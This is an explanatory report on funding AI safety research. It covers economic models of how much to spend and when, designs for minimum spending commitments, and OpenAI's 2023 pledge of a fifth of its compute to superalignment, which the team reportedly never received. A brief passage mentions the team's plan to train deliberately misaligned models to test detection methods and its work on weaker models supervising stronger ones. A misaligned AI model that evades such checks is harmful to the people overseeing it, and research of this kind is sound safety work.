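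Jones handles the uncertainty by trying many values for effectiveness, drawn at random between 0 and 99 per cent, and averaging the results. But that range is still an assumption, and a different one would give a different average. Lashkari suggests considering people who dislike unknown odds and therefore choose the option with the best worst case. How much they would spend depends on what the worst case is. They would spend more than Jones recommends if it is a high risk that money can reduce, but nothing if it is that money has no effect.

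Another objection is that the field could not absorb the money. At $1 million per researcher, the middle cost assumed above, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 people, while the middle estimate is that four leading companies employ 290 safety researchers. Money can be spent faster on compute than on hiring, but giving outside researchers as much compute as Anthropic uses for training, research and its own work would cost about $12 billion a year, 4 per cent of the $310 billion. In Jones's model, returns diminish with the amount spent but not with how fast spending rises, so $310 billion works as well in the first year as in the tenth, whereas a real programme would have to start much smaller.

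Some economists think that slowing AI development would reduce the risk more than money would. Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, wrote that slowing it dramatically is the only known method of reducing the risk, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so a country can't really choose safety spending separately. Jones could reply that his *x* may include income lost through delay, just as the cost of Covid was mostly lost output. Delay could then be compared with research by how much risk each removes per dollar. His August slides list slowing down as one possible strategy.

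Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI company that initially uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Taking compute from customers to increase safety research reduces their service, while taking it from capability research slows that research down. In the model, halving the compute for capability research reduces its speed to about 71 per cent of the original. The slowdown gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to the dangerous AI models already in use.

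Gan's main scenario assumes, rather than estimates, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers this to 51 per cent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These results assume that customers lose no more than 11.5 per cent of their services and that no capability arrives more than a year late, so they don't show what a long pause would do.

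The cheaper source of compute also depends on how much of its compute the company already uses for research. If the share is above about 64 per cent, capability research is cheaper. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a harm from delay that Jones leaves out. People alive today will die of other causes if advanced AI doesn't arrive in time to help them, so even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting for their sake. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

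### When to spend

Each extra dollar spent on research in the same year usually achieves less, because the best projects and people get money first. This favours spreading money over several years. Early research also has more time to be useful, since later researchers can build on it and developers have time to use it. But a donor who saves money earns interest and may find better projects later.

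Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, weighed these effects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In their model, a single fund holds all the money donors have set aside for AI risk. Each year it spends some on research and some on gaining influence over AI development, and invests the rest. As knowledge and influence build up over time, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The date AGI will arrive is uncertain.

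The study assumes steeply diminishing returns, with a doubling of a year's research spending speeding up progress by only 23 per cent. At that rate, $50 million in each of two years produces about 62 per cent more progress than $100 million in one year. Starting early is therefore valuable, because a donor who waits can't make up the lost years by spending heavily at the end.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. Donors were spending at most 3 per cent at the time. The highest rate applies if AGI is likely around 2030 and is hard to make safe. For the $4 billion fund in the study, the range is $200 million to $1.4 billion a year.

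The best schedule improved the chance of a good outcome by 5 to 15 per cent compared with spending only the interest. The gain over continuing at roughly the existing rate was 15 to 50 per cent in one version of the study and 5 to 35 per cent in another. These are relative gains, so a 10 per cent improvement would raise a 50 per cent chance to 55 per cent.

These gains depend on about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. An early reader found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. One made the value of waiting depend on whether the user entered money in dollars or in millions. Cook replied that this did not affect the main results. The starting capital also shrank, because more than half of the wealth behind the estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after the study appeared.

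*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model in which donors can change their spending only once a decade, which is too coarse for anyone who expects AGI within a few years. In Gan's model, which covers just 18 months, it is also better to spend on safety early, because knowledge gained at the start lowers the danger at every later stage. In some economic growth models it is better to spend later, since richer societies can give up consumption more easily. Gan's result differs partly because the danger in his model ends with the 18 months, so later safety research has little left to prevent.

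### Pandemics, asteroids and defence

Jones also argues from Covid that, since the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality of about 0.3 per cent, it should be willing to pay at least as much to avoid a larger risk from AI. The comparison shows that a rich country can accept a large, sudden loss to save lives but, as Jones acknowledges, not that the loss was the right size.

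The two cases also differ in the benefits of the sacrifice. People who stayed at home knew how this protected them and received much of the benefit themselves. Nobody has a comparable way to avoid extinction by AI, and a country that pays for safety research protects everyone else too. Lashkari considers climate change a possible parallel, although its dangers are more predictable. He puts American spending on it at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP, close to Jones's figure of 1 per cent but far below Jones's average of 8 per cent.

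Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tested Jones's approach against asteroid defence, where the danger is also global. She uses a generous estimate of $3 billion for American spending and guesses that it halved the risk, lowering the chance of a deadly collision over ten years by 12 in a million. If the government chose that amount by weighing costs against lives, it valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses.

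Her figure is probably somewhat low, because she includes asteroids that would destroy one city and treats them as if they would kill the whole population. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the value to about $1.2 million. That is still far below Jones's benchmark, even though a 2023 survey found that only 9 per cent of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA.

Chevalier's comparison with low spending on asteroids is better evidence of what governments will spend than of what they should spend. She agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, and she suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Each country also has a reason to let others bear the cost, and that reason is stronger with AI because a country that slows its own development also gives up income.

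Military spending is a weaker comparison. Klement calculates in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a post on an investment blog, that Jones's 15.8 per cent of GDP is about four times what the American government spends on defence. Defence budgets show that a country can pay for protection against unlikely disasters for decades. But armed forces have had generations to build up their staff and suppliers, and they protect mainly the country that pays for them. They also do more than prevent catastrophes, so their budgets don't show how much a country would pay for prevention alone.

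## The case for a minimum commitment, and what a given minimum buys

Economists can use models to estimate how much a country should spend on AI safety research, but an estimate doesn't oblige anyone to pay. A minimum commitment is one way to get the money from a particular company or government. It can be a fixed yearly sum, a share of research spending, a share of compute, or a levy paid into a fund outside the company.

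### Four designs

A fixed sum is the easiest minimum to state. A figure of $2 million a year is convenient for working out what a small minimum would buy, though nobody seems to have published a proposal for that amount. The $7.5 million OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project is a real example of a voluntary fixed sum, though OpenAI announced a single grant rather than a yearly one.

A share of research spending rises and falls with the budget. The best-known proposals ask for one third.

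A minimum set as a share of compute reserves machines rather than money. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies eventually use at least 25 per cent of their compute for safety research whose results they publish, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. It also suggests they use at least 70 per cent to serve customers, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. The proposal is therefore meant to slow AI development as well as support safety research.

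A levy takes the choice of projects away from the company. Gan notes that Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, should fund safety research. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) proposes a fund that governments would pay for, at least at first. Eleven countries that have AI safety institutes, or plans for one, would contribute 1 per cent of their total government spending on research and development.

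Fox puts these countries' combined GDP at $60 trillion and assumes that governments pay for about a fifth of all research and development. If total research and development spending averages 3 per cent of GDP, as his result roughly implies, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year. He calls this an almost tenfold increase because he put world spending on alignment at no more than $400 million. Spending has since grown, but the fund would still provide about twice what the thirteen private funders expect to give in 2026.

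Fox also mentions tax credits for companies that invest in alignment research. A credit costs taxpayers money instead of raising it, and gives companies a financial reason to describe ordinary work as alignment.

### The one-third proposals

In October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, a group of researchers asked AI companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. The group included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a Nobel laureate (Insurance Journal, 2023).

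*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024, kept the one-third share for safety from the 2023 version. It addresses "major tech companies and public funders" and describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That description holds only if about another third goes to work that is neither safety nor capability research. If all the rest goes to capability research, safety receives half as much.

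The paper gives reasons for spending more on safety, but it doesn't calculate why the minimum should be a third. It estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and it argues that larger models won't solve problems such as dishonest output or unpredictable behaviour in new situations. The research it wants funded includes reducing bias and representing the values of different populations, as well as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore meet the minimum while spending much less than a third on preventing catastrophes.

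Scientists from China and the West made a similar request that month. They met at Ditchley Park in England from 18 to 20 October 2023, for what FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes as the first such dialogue. Their statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, asks leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" under which a third of their AI research and development budgets would go to safety. It also asks government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and nonprofits "in at least the same proportion".

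This wording is closer to a true minimum commitment than the *Science* version, and it mentions only safety, not ethical use. But the request doesn't specify which research counts or who would check. The two documents also aren't independent endorsements, because at least six of the people behind the Ditchley statement, including Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, also wrote the *Science* paper, according to the list of names in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

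Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost roughly $11.9 billion a year at the rate of early 2026. Committing a third of that to safety would raise its safety compute from an estimated $712 million a year to about $4 billion. If each safety researcher kept using $5.5 million of compute a year, the company would need about 720 of them instead of the 130 assumed earlier. It could buy some of that research from outside groups or let AI agents do more of it, but it could hardly reach a third within a year without lowering its standards or widening its definition of safety.

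### What $2 million buys

The number of researchers that $2 million supports depends on where they work and what the figure includes.

| What the money pays for | Assumed yearly cost | Number for $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| People on independent research or training stipends | $100,000 | 20 |
| Company researchers, low cost | $300,000 | 7 |
| Company researchers, McAleese's highest cost for 2023 | $600,000 | 3 |
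| Company researchers, middle cost assumed for 2025 | $1 million | 2 |
| Anthropic researchers, including their compute | $6.5 million | 0.3 |

Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund used a rate of $100,000 per person, at which $2 million would support 20 people. The fund expected to divide its money between researchers and people moving into the field, so only some of the 20 would be doing research. By its estimates, $2 million split evenly would support 10 to 20 people in training and 4 to 10 full-time researchers.

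At the size of the Alignment Project's average grant, $2 million would pay for about three outside projects.

A minimum of $2 million a year would do almost nothing at a leading AI company, although what it buys could be useful and the sum is large for a university group or a small nonprofit. Meta has five safety researchers by the low outside count, and at $600,000 each they would cost $3 million a year. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have more, so all four companies already exceed the minimum and could comply without hiring anyone.

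| Yearly research budget | $2 million as a share | 5% of the budget | One third of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 33% | $300,000 | $2 million |
| $40 million | 5% | $2 million | $13 million |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | $50 million | $333 million |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | $500 million | $3.3 billion |

A fixed minimum of $2 million is a third of a start-up's $6 million research budget but one five-thousandth of a $10 billion one. Its share also shrinks quickly as a company's budget grows. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion of the same quarter in 2025. If a budget grew at that rate, a fixed sum that began as 1 per cent of it would fall to 0.25 per cent after one year and about 0.06 per cent after two.

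A fixed share of compute, by contrast, grows with the company's total. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a 5 per cent share for safety doubles too. This helps safety research keep pace with capability research, but the safety team has to find good uses for the extra compute just as quickly.

The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum of 25 per cent of all compute, which would be about $4.5 billion a year at Anthropic. This is slightly more than the one-third proposals require, because those apply only to compute used for research. The project suggests starting at 5 per cent, close to the 4 per cent that Anthropic's safety work seems to use already. Anthropic might still have to change a good deal to comply, since only research whose results it publishes would count.

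### Harm to other people

Supporters of a minimum point out that a company's owners would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. People familiar with Anthropic's share offering expect a valuation of up to $2 trillion, roughly the most its shareholders could lose on their shares. At $10 million per life, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A company that counted only its shareholders' money would therefore value a small cut in the risk of extinction at less than a thousandth of its value to the public.

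Real companies take more than that into account, because their managers don't want to die either and customers pay for reliable products. Bengio and colleagues also want the law to hold developers liable for harms they could reasonably foresee, which would make companies bear some of the cost. But no company could pay damages on the scale of $3,400 trillion, and after the worst disasters nobody would be left to sue. For those risks, requiring companies to spend on safety beforehand makes more sense than making them pay damages afterwards.

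Requiring a company to spend more on safety research doesn't ensure that the money goes to problems it would otherwise neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted nine company papers on safety evaluations, three on honest AI, two on designing systems to be safe from the start and none on the safety of many AI systems interacting. The counts are old and papers are an imperfect measure of effort, but the pattern is plausible, since a company needs evaluations before it can release a model. If a minimum covers safety research in general, a company can meet it by doing more of the research it already wants to do.

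Even research on the right problem can be bad. A manager with compute to use up before the end of the year could run a thousand slightly different experiments and learn little. Supporters can answer that a minimum only has to provide the resources, and others can judge the work. A levy makes this easier because outside reviewers choose the projects, as they did for the Alignment Project. Fox adds that a serious attempt to solve alignment would be valuable even if it failed, because governments would learn that they could not rely on a technical solution. This is a good argument for well-run research, but governments would learn very little from the failure of work done only to meet the minimum.

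### Pressure from competitors

A company that moves compute to safety research may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a choice between building unsafe systems and losing ground to competitors who take more risks. If a law sets the same minimum for every company, each can spend more on safety without giving the others an advantage.

In the main scenario of Gan's model, each percentage point of compute that a company moves out of capability research delays the end of the 18-month development period by 0.11 months, or about three days. By the same formula, raising safety from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, with the increase taken entirely from capability research, would delay it by about two months.

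Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says leading American companies are often only a few months apart. On these figures, a company would lose little by adopting a small minimum alone, but it could lose the lead by adopting a minimum of 25 per cent. Competition is therefore a much stronger reason to legally require large minimums than small ones. Companies do sometimes act alone. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic chose to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

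A national law would still leave foreign companies free to spend less. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so American companies could probably be delayed by three months and stay ahead. The AI Futures Project also expects slower American progress to slow Chinese companies, because they would have less advanced models and methods to copy or steal. That may be right, but the effect would shrink as Chinese companies do more original research.

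A fixed dollar minimum could hurt small companies more than large ones. A law that required $2 million from every company would take a third of a start-up's $6 million research budget, and might lead it to close or sell itself to a larger rival. A percentage is fairer, although a small company would still have to pay an auditor and keep detailed records.

A size threshold would avoid most of this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind a bill that Anthropic drafted would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The law firm's summary mentions tests, safety plans and outside evaluators but no spending minimum. A spending minimum could use the same thresholds. For a company that spends $1 billion on research, $2 million is a negligible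 0.2 per cent of that spending.

A spending threshold gives companies a good reason to keep their research budgets just below it. If a company owes 5 per cent of its whole research budget once it passes $1 billion, raising the budget from $999 million to $1.001 billion means it suddenly owes about $50 million. Applying the 5 per cent only to spending above $1 billion removes the jump. A company with a budget of $1.2 billion would then owe $10 million.

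### A steady budget

A company can quickly cut a research team that took years to build. A minimum commitment that lasts several years lets a safety team hire people and begin long projects without worrying that the company will reassign its computers to the next product launch. A commitment of money alone protects the team less than it seems to. If the cost of a researcher rises from $600,000 to $1 million, $2 million pays for two researchers instead of three. The team also needs compute, which the company may be much less willing to give up than cash.

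A constant share is not the best schedule in Gan's model, because spending more early works better. If the compute comes only from customers, the best constant share is about 15 per cent, which lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Starting at 26 per cent and later dropping to 5 lowers it to 52 per cent, and the best schedule lowers it to 51. The constant share still achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible reduction. The AI Futures Project would raise the share over time rather than lower it, from 5 to 25 per cent, so that regulators can learn how to run the rule before much depends on it.

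The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research instead of a permanent minimum. If a company passed one, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff into making that research safer or into spreading existing AI more widely. This avoids paying for safety work that may turn out to be unnecessary. But a company that waits until it passes a threshold will need experienced safety researchers just when its competitors are looking for them too. A modest permanent minimum, with a larger one beyond the threshold, would address both concerns. Bengio and colleagues similarly want both a third of budgets for safety and rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities.

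The more serious worry is that companies will treat the minimum as the normal amount. A finance director who learns that the law requires 5 per cent may ask why the safety team receives 6. At Anthropic's estimated rate of spending, cutting safety's share of research compute by one percentage point would remove about $119 million a year. To replace it, about 60 other companies would each have to spend an extra $2 million a year. A minimum set below the largest spender's current level can therefore reduce total spending even if every company complies.

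One remedy is to require each company to spend the legal minimum or its own average share over the past few years, whichever is higher. This discourages cuts, but it also penalizes a company for a year of heavy spending by raising its minimum afterwards. Letting companies reduce their share gradually would lessen this problem. Other industries have more experience with spending minimums than AI does, and could show how companies behave in practice.

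### Checking the number

Vague promises are hard to enforce. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the controls. Gan points out that the accord does not set a minimum share of compute for safety research. An auditor can argue with a company for months about whether its monitoring is good enough, but can easily tell that 4 per cent falls short of a 5 per cent minimum.

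That advantage disappears if the company can decide what counts towards the 4 per cent. The most practical objection to minimums is that companies can relabel existing work, because so much ordinary work has some connection to safety. Together, companies spend at least $300 million a year on staff who refine models after their initial training. If they could count that spending, it would cover a $2 million minimum 150 times over without any new research.

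Outsiders cannot detect this by reading what companies publish. The forum post *How much of AI labs' research is safety* describes an attempt to measure safety's share of companies' research by having a Google language model classify the titles of their research outputs. Titles don't show how many people or machines a project used, and unpublished work has no public title. The post also warns against simple comparisons between companies, because Google DeepMind's list is an index of papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic put selected posts on their websites.

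An auditor inside the company could do better, but would need records that may not exist. Anthropic told investors that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6 per cent estimate relied on staff doing their best to label one week's work.

The AI Futures Project proposes a publication rule under which auditors would not have to decide which projects are really about safety. The group would set the initial minimum at 5 per cent because little would be lost even if all of it went to capability work. Safety researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details, such as a model's design, but the auditors would make sure that any capability advance was published.

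The publication rule could make the research less useful, because staff might avoid experiments on the company's newest models and training code to keep them secret, although the safety of those systems matters most. The project's alternative is for auditors to confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability advances. The minimum would then vary with that gain. This would protect secrets, but it relies on the kind of judgement that the publication rule is meant to avoid.

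Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research might work. In the ten where it doesn't advance capability, a regulator who fixes the shares in advance does almost as well as one who knows which possibility is true, with at most 0.15 percentage points of extra risk in the main case. When the regulator doesn't know whether safety research also advances capability, the extra risk can reach 5.9 points. These results come from a model with assumed dangers, but they give a reason to measure how much safety research advances capability before debating whether the minimum should be 12 or 15 per cent.

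A levy that funds outside researchers prevents most relabelling of a company's other work as safety research, because the company doesn't keep the money. The company can still cut its own safety team, so a regulator would also have to watch internal spending. Outside researchers also lack the access to unreleased models that employees have. A levy seems best suited to research that many groups can do on open models, and a compute minimum to research that only the company can do.

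### What a checkable commitment must define

A commitment should be precise enough that two honest accountants would reach the same figure from it. That requires details that a short public promise usually leaves out.

| What to define | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The companies it covers | A group could put its capability research in a subsidiary outside the commitment. |
| The total to which a percentage applies | For Anthropic, 5% of research compute is about $590 million a year and 5% of all compute about $900 million. |
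| The work that counts | Instruction training, security and routine monitoring could each use up a small minimum. |
| Mixed projects | A company could count them in full, in part or only when safety is the main effect. |
| The value of compute and shares | Valuing compute by lost sales can make the same experiment look almost seven times as expensive. |
| The period | A large training run can change safety's share for weeks. |
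| The starting level | If existing work counts, the commitment may add nothing. |
| The auditor's access | Published papers don't show how a company used its machines. |
| The result of a shortfall | Without one, missing the target costs only some embarrassment. |

A usable minimum commitment for a large AI company might require it to devote at least 5 per cent of its compute to safety research each calendar year, measured in hours of chip use and adjusted for the power of the chips. Only projects whose main purpose is to prevent serious harm would count, which would exclude routine security, the running of existing safeguards and ordinary instruction training. The company would label each project before it began, so that staff could not reclassify other work at the end of the year to meet the target, and an outside auditor would check a random sample. A separate minimum for the number of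 researchers would stop the company from meeting the target with compute that its staff had no time to use well.

The penalty for missing a minimum needs to be set as carefully as the percentage, because a company would obey the minimum only if the payment were based on what the compute could earn. Suppose a company gives safety research $100 million less compute than it promised and has to pay the same amount to an outside research fund. Anthropic earned $6.84 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If the company could sell the missing compute at that rate, it would bring in $684 million and keep $584 million after paying the fund.

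## What AI companies have promised to spend, and what they did

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it then had for research on controlling future AI systems. This is the best-known case of an AI company committing a stated share of its resources to safety. OpenAI closed the team leading this research after about ten months, and people familiar with the team's work told a reporter that it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

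Companies have also offered outside researchers grants through programmes of a stated size, and made general pledges to governments. The safety pledges they made to the White House in 2023 named no sum, so they are easy to keep and almost useless as evidence about spending.

### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set a goal of solving the problem in four years and announced a new team to work on it, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of compute to let the system do much of the remaining research. They would test their methods partly by training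 misaligned models on purpose and checking that the methods caught them.

The promise applies to the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the promised amount stays the same however much the company grows. If that compute came to 100 units a year and OpenAI's total then doubled every year, the promised 20 units would be a fifth of the total in the first year and a fortieth in the fourth.

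The wording also leaves open how much of the compute was due in each year. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody ever explained this to the researchers. The promise could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The table applies these readings to the invented company, with each year's share of its total compute in brackets.

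| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 (1.3%) |

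Alignment gets about 5 per cent of the compute over the whole period under the most generous reading, and little more than 1 per cent under the other two. Compute may also grow faster than the assumed doubling every year. Anthropic's compute bill quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate 20 units would be 0.3 per cent of the total in the fourth year. The proposals to spend a third of research budgets on safety avoid this problem because the third applies to each new budget.

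Readers could easily miss the limit. The South China Morning Post ran a headline about the effort taking a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, and most people would understand the promise that way. In July 2026, when the fourth year of OpenAI's promise began, Anthropic used an estimated 4 per cent of its compute for safety work. In the example, OpenAI's promise would by then require at most 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

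It is also unclear who was to receive the compute. OpenAI first said the 20 per cent was for "this effort", just after introducing the team, but later said it was for the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected many teams to contribute. The company could therefore fairly count compute that other teams used on that problem. Counting work on the safety of ChatGPT would have been harder to justify, because OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to that.

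### What the team received

Kahn, who writes for Fortune, spoke to about six people familiar with the team. They all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

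OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, relayed a similar account from someone on the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. This person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

The evidence has weaknesses. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and members of a team that had just lost its leaders and its compute had reason to be angry. He doesn't report how much the team received, so the shortfall could have been moderate or nearly total. But some sources spoke despite fearing they would lose their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The company had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced that term and would change it.

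When Leike resigned in May 2024, he made part of the complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", that its research was becoming harder to do, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the missing compute. Together, this evidence makes it likely that the team received much less than its members had reason to expect, though it doesn't show how much less.

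The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work at the company, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, and in either case the team had to compete for compute every quarter despite the company's promise.

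OpenAI could reply that the four years don't end until July 2027. Its research plan needed the most compute at the end, once an automated researcher existed, so low use in the first year was not in itself a breach. In the example, the smaller readings of the pledge require 20 units in total, or about nine days of the company's compute in the fourth year. If OpenAI's compute has grown at least as fast as in the example, it can still meet the pledge on those readings with a small share of its compute, and may already have done so through other teams' work.

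This defence is weaker than it sounds, because saving compute for later is different from refusing requests from researchers who have experiments ready. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Compute in 2023 would also have been more useful than the same amount in 2027, because later researchers could have built on the results.

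### The end of the team

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would move its work into the company's wider research, according to Goldman (2024). OpenAI assigned the remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. In 2025, outsiders counted 15 safety researchers at OpenAI from public web pages, a different basis from the earlier figure, so the two numbers don't show that the company cut its safety staff by ten.

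Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI presented the change as a way to stop isolating the safety researchers. This could help, because researchers who work beside the people building a new model may learn of its problems earlier and get their methods used more easily. But Holmes thinks critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority.

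The reorganisation also made the promise harder to check. An outsider could have asked how much compute the team of 25 used, but once its members were working in several groups alongside capability researchers, someone would first have to decide which of each group's experiments counted towards the promise.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and writing that the company needed to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn does not report them saying anything about the 20 per cent. He says their approach puts much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make more powerful future models safe.

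That may be a sensible way to do safety research, since researchers learn faster from a model they can test. But OpenAI had promised the compute for work on future systems. If it moved the effort to tests of its next product, it could break the promise even as its total spending on safety rose. OpenAI does not seem to have published since then how much compute it has given to aligning superintelligence.

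OpenAI would have prevented most of the dispute by adding a few sentences to its announcement that stated how many chip-hours the 20 per cent represented, set an amount for each year and named someone outside the research division to report on the commitment. It could also have reserved the compute before the first quarterly review, so that product managers had to ask the safety team for machines rather than the other way round.

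### Grants to outside researchers

During the team's brief existence, OpenAI also offered grants to outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes a $10 million programme, run with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on subjects such as interpretability and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs.

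OpenAI's programme could have paid for five of the largest grants, 100 of the smallest or 66 fellowships. OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline. It did not require previous work on alignment and said it was especially keen to bring new people into the field. Funding a newcomer is more likely to add research than funding someone who already has a grant for the same project, although newcomers need time to learn and someone to supervise their work.

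The full $10 million should not count as company spending, because OpenAI didn't say how much of it Schmidt would contribute and the figure is only the amount offered.

Half of a student's fellowship, $75,000, would have paid for about two minutes of Anthropic's compute at the company's early 2026 rate of spending. The same amount could last a year for a student experimenting on small open models. OpenAI's grants could therefore support useful research, but they could not replace the compute its own team wanted, because some of the team's ideas had to be tested on the company's most advanced systems.

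Part of the payment record is public for two other sources of company money. One list of recipients accounts for about half of the money in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The list's title refers to new grantees, so the fund presumably made earlier grants and may have awarded most of its money.

The OpenAI Foundation had paid out about a fifth of its $1 billion pledge by late September 2026. The foundation may spread payments for approved agreements over several years, so this pace isn't necessarily slow. Neither the pledge nor the amount paid measures spending on safety research, because only part of the money is for AI safety.

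OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the UK's Alignment Project is easier to track because the government institute that runs the project chose the 60 recipients and announced them. A company that wants credit for a grant promise could copy this arrangement by paying the whole sum upfront to an independent body that would publish each award and payment.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and reporting their limits. In one of them, the companies "commit generally" to several things, including "advancing AI safety research", but it sets no amount, share of spending or date.

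Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 per cent. The whole group discussed the rest.

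The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 per cent). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the deadline for evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

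Companies that make no images or audio automatically received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, which helped to raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. Without the four questions on labelling, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent. A similar rule affects the average for protecting model weights, which the study gives as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The difference matches the full marks that Palantir received because it doesn't seem to develop frontier models.

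Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for advancing safety research. The evidence behind a few of the answers shows that the point is a poor measure of spending.

| Company | Point for safety research | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Research on interpretability and on supervising AI systems |
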